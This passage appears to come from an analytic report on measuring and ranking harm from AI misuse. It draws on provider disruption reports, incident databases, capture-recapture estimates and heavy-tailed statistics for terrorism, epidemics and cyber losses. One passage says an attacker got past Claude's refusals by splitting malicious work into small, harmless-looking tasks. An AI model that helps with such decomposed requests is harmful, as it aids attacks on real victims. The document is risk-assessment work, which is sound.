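AI companies publish similar evidence about people they catch misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, influence operations, fraud and biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical of misuse. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons and five concern biology, but these counts depend on which cases Anthropic selected, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is relative to the other.

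A ban shows that the provider judged a user to have broken its rules, but the user may have meant no harm. The people in the five biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. In one case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

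The request came through a platform that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's operator regained access within days and began sending biology requests to more permissive models, so the ban was also poor evidence that the activity had stopped.

The number of accounts is a poor measure of an operation's scale. One subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. An Iranian attacker used 16 organizations registered with Anthropic. A Russia-based group developing a drone swarm had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Counting operators instead of accounts would correct for the duplicates, but would still give the national surveillance system the same weight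 as a small scam.

Companies also count different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in one year. A network can contain many accounts, so the two figures don't show which company's models are misused more.

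The 832 accounts are a subset, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to classify their methods. The authors gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, the chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to become about 2.5 times as high. The authors also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which is evidence of a real change in behaviour.

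The risk score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that an attacker with working malware but no known victim would still score highly, which helps defenders decide whom to investigate. The score does not estimate expected harm, which requires multiplying harm by its probability, so that an attack with no chance of success adds nothing.

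An influence operation can lead to bans even if it did little measurable harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts that OpenAI found attracted little or no engagement. OpenAI considers the cases significant because they show which narratives the operators were testing. Both cases belong in a list of methods, but they support only a very small estimate of the harm done.

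### Attackers whom the provider cannot see

The number of banned accounts also depends on the share of attackers who use that provider's models. Suppose 100 groups use a company's model and it catches half of them, so it bans 50. If half of the groups then move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, the company will ban only 25, even though all 100 groups are still active.

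Several attackers in Anthropic's cases relied partly on models that Anthropic didn't control. The Malian surveillance system ran on local models, so the ban interrupted design work but not the system itself. A developer of Chinese electronic-warfare software used a privately hosted model alongside Claude. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes locally run Chinese open-weight models.

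Some attackers remain hard to see even when they use the provider's model. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian attacker, but its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Another criminal used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. The platform that served the virologists used a service that retained no data, which hid the content of their requests.

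Providers also depend on one another's tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted an investigation of a Cambodian scam network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use several AI models in one operation. If two companies each ban accounts belonging to the same network, adding their totals counts that network twice.

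### Incident databases and press attention

AI incident databases collect cases from many companies and countries, including some that no provider has disclosed. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) describes two of them, the OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database, as valuable for surveying the range of documented incidents, but notes limits that include reliance on crowdsourcing and inconsistent standards. Company filings do not make up for these limits, because they tend to discuss AI risk too generically to show how often incidents occur or how serious they are.

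A misuse case usually reaches a public database only if someone notices the harm, recognizes that AI played a part and publicizes it. Each step makes some kinds of misuse more likely to be recorded than others. A deepfake of a politician is newsworthy and visibly artificial, while the victim of a phishing email may never learn that a model wrote it. If the press reported nine out of 10 political deepfakes but only five out of 1,000 AI-assisted thefts, the database would contain more deepfakes, even though thefts were 100 times as common.

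Press attention also changes over time. If a prominent case leads journalists to look for similar ones, the reported share of thefts might rise from 0.5% to 2%, and the count from 5 to 20, with no change in crime. Once the subject becomes routine, the count may fall while thefts increase. Press coverage is probably more complete for disasters than for small crimes, so a database may capture the largest public events better than the total number of incidents. It will still miss a large theft that the victim keeps secret.

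### Estimating the missing cases

GovAI's cybercrime estimate rests partly on victimization surveys, which do not depend on detection by police. These surveys work best for common harms that victims notice. A survey of 10,000 people has a 90% chance of including no victims of a crime that affects one person in 100,000. If those 10,000 represent 50 million adults, a single respondent who reports a $1 million loss adds $5 billion to the national estimate. Surveys also provide little information about whether AI was involved, and none about the severity of a biological attack that has not happened.

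Another method estimates a total from the overlap between two independent lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many appear in a second catch. Suppose a provider identifies 200 criminal groups and the police identify 150, with 30 on both lists. The provider found 30 of the 150 groups on the police list, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all groups, there are about 1,000 in total, and about 680 of them are on neither list.

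The estimate fails if the lists are not independent. Suppose the provider tells the police about 50 groups they would otherwise have missed. The police list then grows to 200 and the overlap to 80, so the same calculation gives only 500 groups. Tips like the one from WhatsApp to OpenAI make lists dependent in this way. Groups skilled enough to avoid both lists also make the estimate too low, while failing to recognize that two names belong to the same group makes it too high. With only a few cases, the lists may not overlap, and the method then gives no finite estimate.

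When neither method is available, the evaluator can try a range of detection rates. In the first example, rates of 5% to 50% imply harm of $2 million to $38 million in domain A, which had 200 arrests, and $50 million to $950 million in domain B, which had one. B ranks first even if the two domains have different detection rates within that range. But if detection in A could be as low as 1%, its harm could reach $198 million and the order would no longer be certain. When there are no recorded cases, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the count, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero.

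Finally, providers and police should record how much they search. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 accounts one year and bans 100, then reviews 60,000 the next year and bans 300. Bans have tripled, but the share of reviewed accounts banned has halved. Even this share can mislead, because investigators tend to start with the most suspicious accounts, so it falls as they widen the search. Changes in detection tools can also change the count. Anthropic recently introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. If it reports more weapons cases next year, readers will need to know what those classifiers caught that the old ones would have missed.

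## Estimating the size of the worst events from past events

Even a complete record of past attacks may not include one as bad as the worst still to come. An evaluator can estimate how often larger events happen by fitting a curve to the biggest events on record and extending it beyond them. The result depends on which events and which curve the evaluator chooses, and on whether the largest events arise in the same way as the smaller ones.

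### Fitting the tail step by step

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses a procedure that works for any kind of harm with a measurable size.

1. Choose the threshold *m* above which the power law is supposed to hold. For each candidate, fit a power law to the events of size *m* or more and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Keep the threshold with the smallest gap. A threshold that is too low lets in events that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high throws away good data.
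2. Estimate the tail index by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. With *n* events of sizes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ at or above the threshold, the formula is *a* = *n* / Σ ln(*x*ᵢ/*m*).
3. Test the fit. Simulate many datasets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and find the share with a larger gap than the real data. If the share is below 0.1, reject the power law.
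4. Fit other heavy-tailed curves to the same events and use a likelihood ratio test to see whether the data favour one. The usual rival is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve.
5. Bootstrap the uncertainty. Draw a new dataset of the same length at random from the recorded events, allowing repeats, then refit and recalculate the chance of a very large event. The spread over thousands of repetitions shows how uncertain the estimate is.

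Suppose five attacks killed 12, 15, 20, 40 and 200 people, and the threshold is 10. The logarithms in the formula sum to 5.66, so the tail index is 5 / 5.66, or 0.88, and the mean is infinite. Without the largest attack, the index is 1.5 and the mean is finite. The dataset would also pass the test in step 3 easily, because almost any curve is consistent with only five events.

The standard alternative to the power law is the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that an event already above a threshold exceeds it by more than *y*:

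Pr(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and ξ (xi) equals 1/*a* when the tail is heavy. This distribution is popular because of a theorem that Chen and Wang (2024) cite in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. If the excesses over a threshold approach a single distribution shape as the threshold rises, that shape must be this one. The second parameter lets the curve bend near the threshold, which a pure power law cannot do, but it also means estimating two parameters instead of one from the same few events.

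### The chance of an attack as large as 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard applied the procedure to 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, and used the rest to estimate how likely at least one attack of that size had been. The next largest was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500.

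The best threshold for starting the power law was 10 deaths. There were 994 attacks at or above it, with a density exponent of 2.4, so the tail index is 1.4. The chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people is (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Across all 994 attacks, that gives 0.38 expected events of this size, or a 32% chance of at least one. Starting the same power law at one death lowers that chance to 18%. Under that version, 4.0% of deadly attacks would kill ten or more people, but the actual share was 7.5%.

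The bootstrap estimates show how much depends on the other choices.

| Attacks covered | Curve | Threshold | Chance of at least one | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Power law | Fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Worldwide | Power law | Estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Worldwide | Stretched exponential | Fixed at 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Worldwide | Lognormal | Fixed at 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
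| Worldwide, from a second database | Power law | Estimated each time | 53% | 12–85% |
| Developed countries only | Power law | Fixed at 10 | 23% | 4–50% |
| Developed countries only | Power law | Estimated each time | 3% | 1–5% |

The power law and lognormal estimates differ by a factor of three, but the likelihood ratio test could not distinguish between the two models. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the lognormal for the same kind of data in 2007, so whether it was rejected depended on the test and the events included. For developed countries, moving the threshold changed the estimate about eightfold.

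Clauset and Woodard tested whether the attack was a statistical outlier, which they defined as an event with a probability below about 1%. None of the estimates is that low, so their conclusion that it was not an outlier is well supported. Ranking threats requires more precision, because a threefold uncertainty in the probability of the largest event would make its contribution to expected annual harm equally uncertain.

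The forecast for 2012 to 2021 also depends on how often deadly attacks occur, which is uncertain. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law gives a 46% chance of at least one attack as large as the one in New York, and the lognormal gives 19%. With 400 attacks a year, the chances fall to 12% and 4%, and with 10,000 they rise to 94% and 64%. A range this wide was plausible, since the database records 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006.

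### The dispute over the method

The journal published several responses to the study. In one, a *Discussion*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested whether the bootstrap intervals were reliable. They simulated data from three known distributions, so they knew the true chance of a catastrophe, and ran Clauset and Woodard's code 1,000 times on each. They did this once with the threshold given and once with the code estimating it. A reliable 90% interval should contain the true chance in 90% of runs.

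In four of the six set-ups, the intervals contained the true value as often as intended, to within about two percentage points. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. The 71% came from data that followed a generalised Pareto distribution, which approaches a power law only far out in the tail. The code tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail, so its intervals were often too narrow and too high.

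Clauset and Woodard defended the power law on two grounds in their *Rejoinder* (2013). First, it was the only candidate with a published mechanism that could produce the observed pattern of attacks. Second, simple curves are less prone to overfitting, since raising the threshold shrinks the sample and a flexible curve can then fit the noise. They conceded that there is no clear statistical way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes.

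A simple curve gives estimates that vary less from one sample to the next, but the simulations show that those estimates can be consistently wrong. An evaluator who has no strong reason to believe in one mechanism should report the results of several curves and thresholds, and treat the bootstrap interval from any single curve as the minimum uncertainty.

### Epidemics and the limit of the world's population

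Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated its shape parameter, ξ, at 1.62, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.62. A tail index below 1 implies an infinite mean, which their earlier work on war deaths had also pointed to.

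Because the world's population caps the death toll, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale before fitting. With *L* as the smallest toll considered and *H* as the world's population, they replaced each toll *y* by

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

The formula barely changes the death tolls of ordinary epidemics but sends *H* to infinity. With *H* at 7.7 billion, the world population, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become about 138.7 million, while a hypothetical toll of 7.6 billion becomes about 33 billion. The transformed tolls have no upper limit, so an unbounded distribution can legitimately be fitted to them. Converting the fitted curve back to real deaths gives a finite mean, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean because the data do not show it directly. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

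The shadow mean is very uncertain because ξ has a standard error of 0.52. For example, under a pure power law that starts at 200,000 deaths, with anything above 7.7 billion counted as 7.7 billion, the mean is about 29 million when ξ is 1.62. It is about 4 million if ξ is one standard error lower and about 100 million if ξ is one standard error higher. When ξ is 1.62, almost nine-tenths of the mean comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, the worst in the data.

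Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and ξ stayed above 1. This test addresses errors in old chronicles, but not whether they fitted the right curve. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics and found that it described them about as well. A power law did equally well only for the 21 largest. The estimated tail index also kept rising as Corral raised the threshold, as it would with lognormal data, whereas for a true power law it should level off.

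Corral's power law and lognormal curves nearly coincide over most of the record and separate beyond it. Among epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people, 6% exceed 100 million deaths under the power law and about 3% under the lognormal. The shares above one billion are 2.9% and 0.4%. The lognormal has a finite mean, but the simple average of the 72 recorded epidemics still underestimates it. With tolls capped at 7.7 billion, the world's population, the lognormal's mean is about 14 million deaths, almost three times that average.

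For a misuse ranking, these data can be used to estimate only severity, meaning how many people a contagious agent might kill once it spreads. That estimate assumes an engineered agent would behave like natural ones. The data contain no information about how often someone would release such an agent.

### Cyber losses and data breaches

Estimates for cyber harm disagree on whether the mean is finite. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) found tail indices of 0.90 and 0.97 for financial losses from malicious incidents in two commercial databases, but both intervals extend above 1, where the mean is finite. The first estimate rests on the 87 largest losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 across business sectors. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used complaints to the French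 police and found an index of 1.24. In a pure power law, that gives a finite mean of about five times the threshold. Commercial databases gather incidents that reach courts, regulators and the news, while people report much smaller losses to the police, so the two kinds of source may cover different populations of events.

The choice of threshold affects the estimate here too. Eling and colleagues used automatic methods to choose the threshold for accounts exposed through negligence. One method kept 2,055 incidents and gave an index of 0.38, while another kept 27 and gave 0.74.

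The number of records lost in a breach has a heavier tail than the financial loss. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 for the number of identities lost per event, and later estimates are lower. One likely reason for the difference between records and financial losses is that the cost per record falls as breaches grow. If total cost rises with the square root of the number of records, an index of 0.43 for records becomes 0.86 for dollars. An evaluator who ranked cyberattack by records lost would therefore overstate how heavy its financial tail is.

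In the most recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) examined events that hit several organizations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a common cause, and found more than 150 shared events, including four known catastrophes. Because claims do not reveal the full economic loss, they measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The tail index was 0.74, so events with ten times as many victims are about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal distribution fitted slightly better, but not significantly so.

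They then extended the curve beyond the largest event, the 2023 theft of data through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. Across the bootstraps, an event 100 times larger, which they put at $200 billion, had a mean return period of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging return periods makes such events look too rare. If half the fits gave a return period of 50 years and half gave 350, the mean return period would be 200 years, but the mean annual chance would be 1.14%, or once in 88 years. An evaluator should average the annual chances first, then convert the result to a return period.

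Another reason to be cautious about this fit is that it predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit only once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the catalogue of past catastrophes that Henderson and colleagues used lists nine such events since 1998. They point out that 82% of the catalogue's losses fell between 1998 and 2004. The mismatch may be explained by a change since then in the process that produces these losses, but that process could change again.

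Data breaches also show the danger of estimating an upper limit from the data. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) fitted a power law with a ceiling. It estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and would rise by half within five years. Yet the 2013 Yahoo breach, whose full extent became public only in 2017, exposed nearly 3 billion accounts. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) places the natural maximum in the tens of billions. A limit based on the number of people or accounts is much safer than one inferred from the largest event so far.

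The table brings the main estimates together.

| Events | Measure of size | Tail index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.4 | Clauset and Woodard |
| Wars | Deaths | About 1 | Clauset and colleagues |
| Epidemics | Deaths | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Cybercrime reported to French police | Money | 1.24 | *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* |
| Malicious cyber incidents | Money | 0.90 | Eling and colleagues |
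| Cyber events with several victims | Organizations affected | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Malicious data breaches | Records | 0.43 | Eling and colleagues |

A lower index does not by itself put a domain higher in the ranking, since the frequency, the threshold and any upper limit matter too.

### When large events come from a different process

All these extrapolations assume that the process behind small events also produces the large ones. This assumption is most plausible when a large event is a small one scaled up, with similar attackers, weapons and obstacles. Clauset and Wiegel describe two mechanisms that would make the assumption true of terrorism. In one, a plot's potential death toll grows exponentially with planning time, while arrests and other setbacks stop a steady share of the surviving plots. If the potential toll doubles every month and 62% of the surviving plots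 end each month, the tail index is 1.4. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up at random, and the number of deaths is proportional to the size of the cell that attacks, which produces a tail index of 1.5.

Nobody has established that either mechanism is right, but both show what could change the tail. If new tools made the potential toll quadruple every month instead of doubling, and the police still stopped plots at the same rate, the index in the planning model would halve to 0.7. The cell model fails if one person can do as much damage as a large group.

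Pooling attacks can also hide differences in the processes behind them. Until 1998 Clauset and Woodard's database covered mainly international attacks, which have a tail index of about 0.9, indicating a much heavier tail than the 1.4 for all attacks. Chemical and biological attacks are so rare in the data that guns and bombs determine almost the whole curve. Extending it to one million deaths would therefore describe bombings on that scale, which are not the attacks people fear could kill so many.

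In cyber insurance, a curve fitted to individual companies' claims would not predict the total loss from an event that hits many companies at once. Suppose an insurer's 10,000 clients have never lost more than $50 million each. A cloud failure that costs every client $1 million would cost $10 billion in total. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, therefore treat such a "cyber hurricane" separately from the frequency and severity of ordinary claims. Henderson and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting their curve only to events that affect more than one firm, but they still assume that a flaw affecting three firms and one affecting thousands belong on the same curve.

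The assumption can fail completely when harm spreads by contagion. In a standard epidemic model, if each case infects 0.9 others on average, one introduced case leads to about ten in total. If each infects 1.1 others, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 18% of the population, or 1.8 million people in a country of 10 million. A slight change in the agent therefore turns a handful of cases into a national disaster, which could not be predicted from any number of outbreaks below the threshold. Self-spreading computer programs have a similar threshold.

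Above that line, small differences in growth rate produce very large differences in outbreak size. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin-tailed distribution even when its death toll has an infinite mean. For example, if growth rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5% a day, the tail index of the number of cases falls from 2 after ten days to 1 after 20 and 0.5 after 40, meaning that the tail gets heavier the longer the outbreak grows unchecked.

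The largest events can be rarer than a curve fitted to past events implies, because people respond as an attack spreads. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about the malware switched off their computers to avoid infection. An evaluator should therefore fit a separate curve to self-spreading attacks. There have been too few deliberate releases of contagious pathogens to fit any curve, so evaluators have to estimate their severity from scenarios that model both the spread and the response.

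## How small samples change the order of a ranking

The simplest way to estimate severity is to average the recorded losses, which requires no fitted curve. When losses are heavy-tailed and the record is short, this average is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Ranking by it can therefore put two domains in the wrong order, even if the record is complete and accurate.

### What fifty events leave out

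Suppose that losses follow a pure power law with minimum *m* and tail index *a*. Setting *x* to *km* in the power-law formula gives the chance that an event exceeds *k* times the minimum:

chance = k^(−a)

Beyond *km* the curve is the same power law again, with *km* as its minimum, so the mean of those events is *k* times the mean of all events. Their share of expected harm is the chance multiplied by that ratio:

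share of harm = k^(−a) × k = k^(1−a)

Newman derives equivalent formulas in terms of the density exponent. The table sets *k* at 100 and considers a record of 50 events.

| | Tail index 1.1 | Tail index 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 11*m* | 3.5*m* |
| Chance that an event exceeds 100*m* | 1 in 158 | 1 in 631 |
| Share of expected harm from those events | 63% | 16% |
| Chance that 50 events include none of them | 73% | 92% |
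| Expected average of a record with none | 4.1*m* | 2.9*m* |
| Expected average of a record with at least one | 30*m* | 10*m* |

At a tail index of 1.1, nearly three-quarters of records contain none of the events that carry most of the harm. The average exceeds the true mean in only about one record in ten, but when it does, it is often much too high.

The usual margin of error can be too small to cover the gap between a record's average loss and the true mean. In a record with no loss above 100*m*, the losses typically have a standard deviation of about 7.7*m*. The 95% interval for the mean then runs from about 1.9*m* to 6.2*m*, which excludes the true value of 11*m*.

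Small samples can reverse the order of two domains whose events are equally frequent. Domain X has a tail index of 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1 million, so its mean loss is $11 million. Domain Y has a tail index of 1.4 and a minimum loss of $2 million, so its mean loss is $7 million. X should therefore rank first. But about two-thirds of the time, neither 50-event record contains a loss above 100 times its domain's minimum. In those cases, the average recorded loss is around $4.1 million for X and $5.9 million for Y, and Y usually ranks first.

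### How much data a stable average needs

When losses vary little, halving the error of an average takes four times as many observations. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives a scaling rule for a family of heavy-tailed distributions with an index *a* between 1 and 2. The rule implies that halving the error takes 2^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times as many observations, which is about 11 times as many at an index of 1.4 and 2,048 times as many at 1.1.

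Small samples can be unreliable even when the variance is finite. Taleb calculates that a power law with an index of 3 needs 543 observations to match the reliability of 30 from a bell curve. With an index of about 1.14, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the land, the requirement rises by more than a billion observations.

Small samples also make harm look less concentrated than it is. In simulations with a tail index of 1.1, *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) found that the worst 1% of events made up an average of 41% of the total in samples of 1,000 and 61% in samples of 100 million, when the true share was 66%. An evaluator who used the recorded share to check whether a domain was heavy-tailed would therefore tend to underestimate its tail. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo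 and Taleb, 2015) examined 565 conflicts over two millennia and estimated that the true mean death toll was at least 1.5 times the recorded average.

Taleb recommends estimating the tail index and calculating the mean from it. This method uses the whole pattern of losses, so it depends less on whether the record includes a giant event. But 50 events don't determine the index well either. Newman's formula gives a standard error of *a*/√*n*, or 0.2 for an estimate of 1.4. An index two standard errors lower would be almost exactly 1, where the mean becomes infinite. An index of 1.1 is within that range, so both columns of the table could describe the same record.

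### Domains with no events at all

If a catastrophe has an annual chance *p* and the years are independent, the chance of 25 years without one is (1 − *p*)^25, which is 5% when *p* is 11.3%. So a 25-year record with no events is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any annual chance from zero to about 11%.

A common shortcut is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* gives as an interval from 0 to 3/*n*, or 0 to 12% here. The exact upper limit is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 5% for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that being able to choose α may matter when interpreting preliminary data. The limit here is 6% at 80% confidence and 17% at 99%.

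The limit holds only if the records would include any event that occurred and conditions stayed the same. If records capture only half of such events, the limit doubles to about 23%. If only the last three years resemble current conditions, because attackers lacked capable AI before then, it rises to 63%.

Neither end of the interval works well for ranking. For an event costing $1 trillion, the expected annual harm could be anywhere from zero to $113 billion. Using zero puts every unprecedented catastrophe last, while using the upper limit favours the domain with the shortest record. Drug regulators have run into the second problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make some side effects that never appeared in trials look more common than they are.

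Taleb argues against ranking risks by recent counts when one of them can multiply. Some commentators called fear of Ebola foolish because the disease had killed only two Americans in 2016. Taleb replies that if two billion people died suddenly, Ebola would be far more likely to be the cause than diabetes or tangled bedsheets. This is a good reason not to treat two deaths as the expected harm, but a ranking also needs the probability of two billion deaths, which his argument doesn't include.

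### What a prior adds

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about the annual chance of an event before looking at the record. The beta distribution is a convenient prior because its updating rule is simple. With parameters *r* and *s*, the prior mean is *r*/(*r* + *s*), and after *n* years without an event the estimate becomes *r*/(*r* + *s* + *n*).

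| Prior (*r*, *s*) | Prior mean | Estimate after 25 years without an event | Expected annual harm of a $1 trillion event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 3.7% | $37 billion |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 1.9% | $19 billion |
| 1, 9 | 10% | 2.9% | $29 billion |
| 1, 99 | 1% | 0.8% | $8 billion |
| 1, 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | $1 billion |

The record rules out a rate of once every two years, but it hardly changes a prior mean of 1% or less. The evaluator gets a usable number instead of an interval that includes zero, but most of the 37-fold range in the last column comes from the choice of prior.

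In the first row, every annual chance is assumed equally likely beforehand, which gives Laplace's rule of succession. The rule adds one imaginary event and one imaginary quiet year to the record. *A Natural Law of Succession* notes that critics have faulted this seemingly neutral rule for giving novel events too much probability and for giving them too little. After 25 quiet years, it implies a 49% chance of at least one event in the next 25. Dividing one unprecedented domain into five scenarios and applying the rule to each separately raises the estimated annual chance of at least one event from 3.7% to 17%.

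A strong prior can outweigh even surprising evidence. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) describes a physics experiment where a theory predicts three events on average and none occur. If the theory is right, there is a 5% chance of seeing no events. If the alternative is that such events never happen, a physicist who was 50% sure of the theory should now be about 5% sure, but one who was 99% sure should still be 83% sure. Two analysts could disagree about a bioweapons forecast after the same 25 quiet years without either making a mistake.

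Taleb objects that Bayesian methods cannot create missing information, so they need a reliable prior. He accepts them for estimating a tail index if its plausible range is already known. The prior for the annual chance of an unprecedented attack has to come from scenarios and expert judgement, and the evaluator should show the ranking under at least two priors.

### The domain with the latest disaster

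Suppose six domains are identical, and each has a 5% chance every year of a $100 billion disaster. The expected annual harm from disasters is then $5 billion in each. An evaluator who averages the last ten years will never get that figure, because each domain's recorded average must be zero, $10 billion or a higher multiple of $10 billion. There is a 95% chance that at least one of the six has had a disaster in those ten years. A domain that has had one will rank above those that haven't, then fall back once the disaster is more than ten years old.

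A disaster should still change the estimate. A single very large loss can rule out a thin tail, as Taleb argues, and a heavy tail remains possible after any number of quiet years. How much the estimate changes depends on how it is calculated. If 50 losses average 2.9*m* and give a tail index of 1.4, adding one loss of 1,000*m* raises the raw average to about 22*m*, more than seven times as high. The index falls to 1.2, and the mean calculated from it rises much less, from 3.5*m* to 6.1*m*.

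### The optimiser's curse

The top item on a list tends to be overestimated even when each estimate is unbiased, because an upward error helps an item reach the top. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The truly highest item has a true value at least as large as the chosen item's, and an estimate no larger. The overestimate of the chosen item is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly highest item's estimate. That error averages zero, so the overestimate cannot average less than zero.

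The top estimate tends to be further above the true value when more items are ranked. Smith and Winkler found that if all items have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the top estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three items, 1.27 with six and 1.54 with ten. If six domains each caused $50 billion of harm and each estimate had a standard error of $20 billion, the highest estimate would average about $75 billion.

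The effect is smaller when the true values are further apart. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that with three items one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published, and the right item ranks first 73% of the time. Errors that affect every item in the same direction, such as a shared assumption about the cost of lost data, also weaken the effect, although they leave all the estimates wrong.

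Auctions provide evidence of this. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It adds that when some items have noisier estimates than others, ranking by raw score selects too many of the noisy ones. In a misuse ranking, the domains with the least data usually have the noisiest estimates. If those estimates are averages of heavy-tailed losses, the domains will often rank too low and occasionally rank first with a greatly inflated figure.

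*The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the error lies in the estimated value of the chosen option, so the choice itself may still be right. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. An evaluator who wants to know only which domain to address first may need a different correction from one who uses the dollar figure to set a budget.

### Partial pooling

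Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. When the domains themselves supply the prior, statisticians call this partial pooling. Each estimate moves towards the average of the group, and the least certain estimates move furthest:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the domain's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across domains. In the invented example below, figures are in billions of dollars a year, the group average is 50 and τ is 20.

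| Domain | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight *w* | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 0.20 | 58 |
| B | 65 | 5 | 0.94 | 64 |
| C | 35 | 10 | 0.80 | 38 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 30 |

A ranks first on its own estimate, but that estimate is so uncertain that pooling puts B ahead. A regains first place if τ is above about 30, and four domains provide too little evidence to tell a τ of 20 from one of 40. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) develops similar methods for experiments with many treatment groups, whose results help show how widely the true effects vary.

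The main objection is that pooling can hide a real outlier. Suppose A's own estimate is $200 billion, with the same standard error of $40 billion, and is correct. With the group average and τ unchanged, pooling cuts the estimate to $80 billion, which understates the real harm by $120 billion. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in online experiments by giving each experiment its own degree of shrinkage. Simulations in the paper's 2026 version showed that one common prior works best when it is correct but shrinks estimates too much when the true effects are larger than the prior implies.
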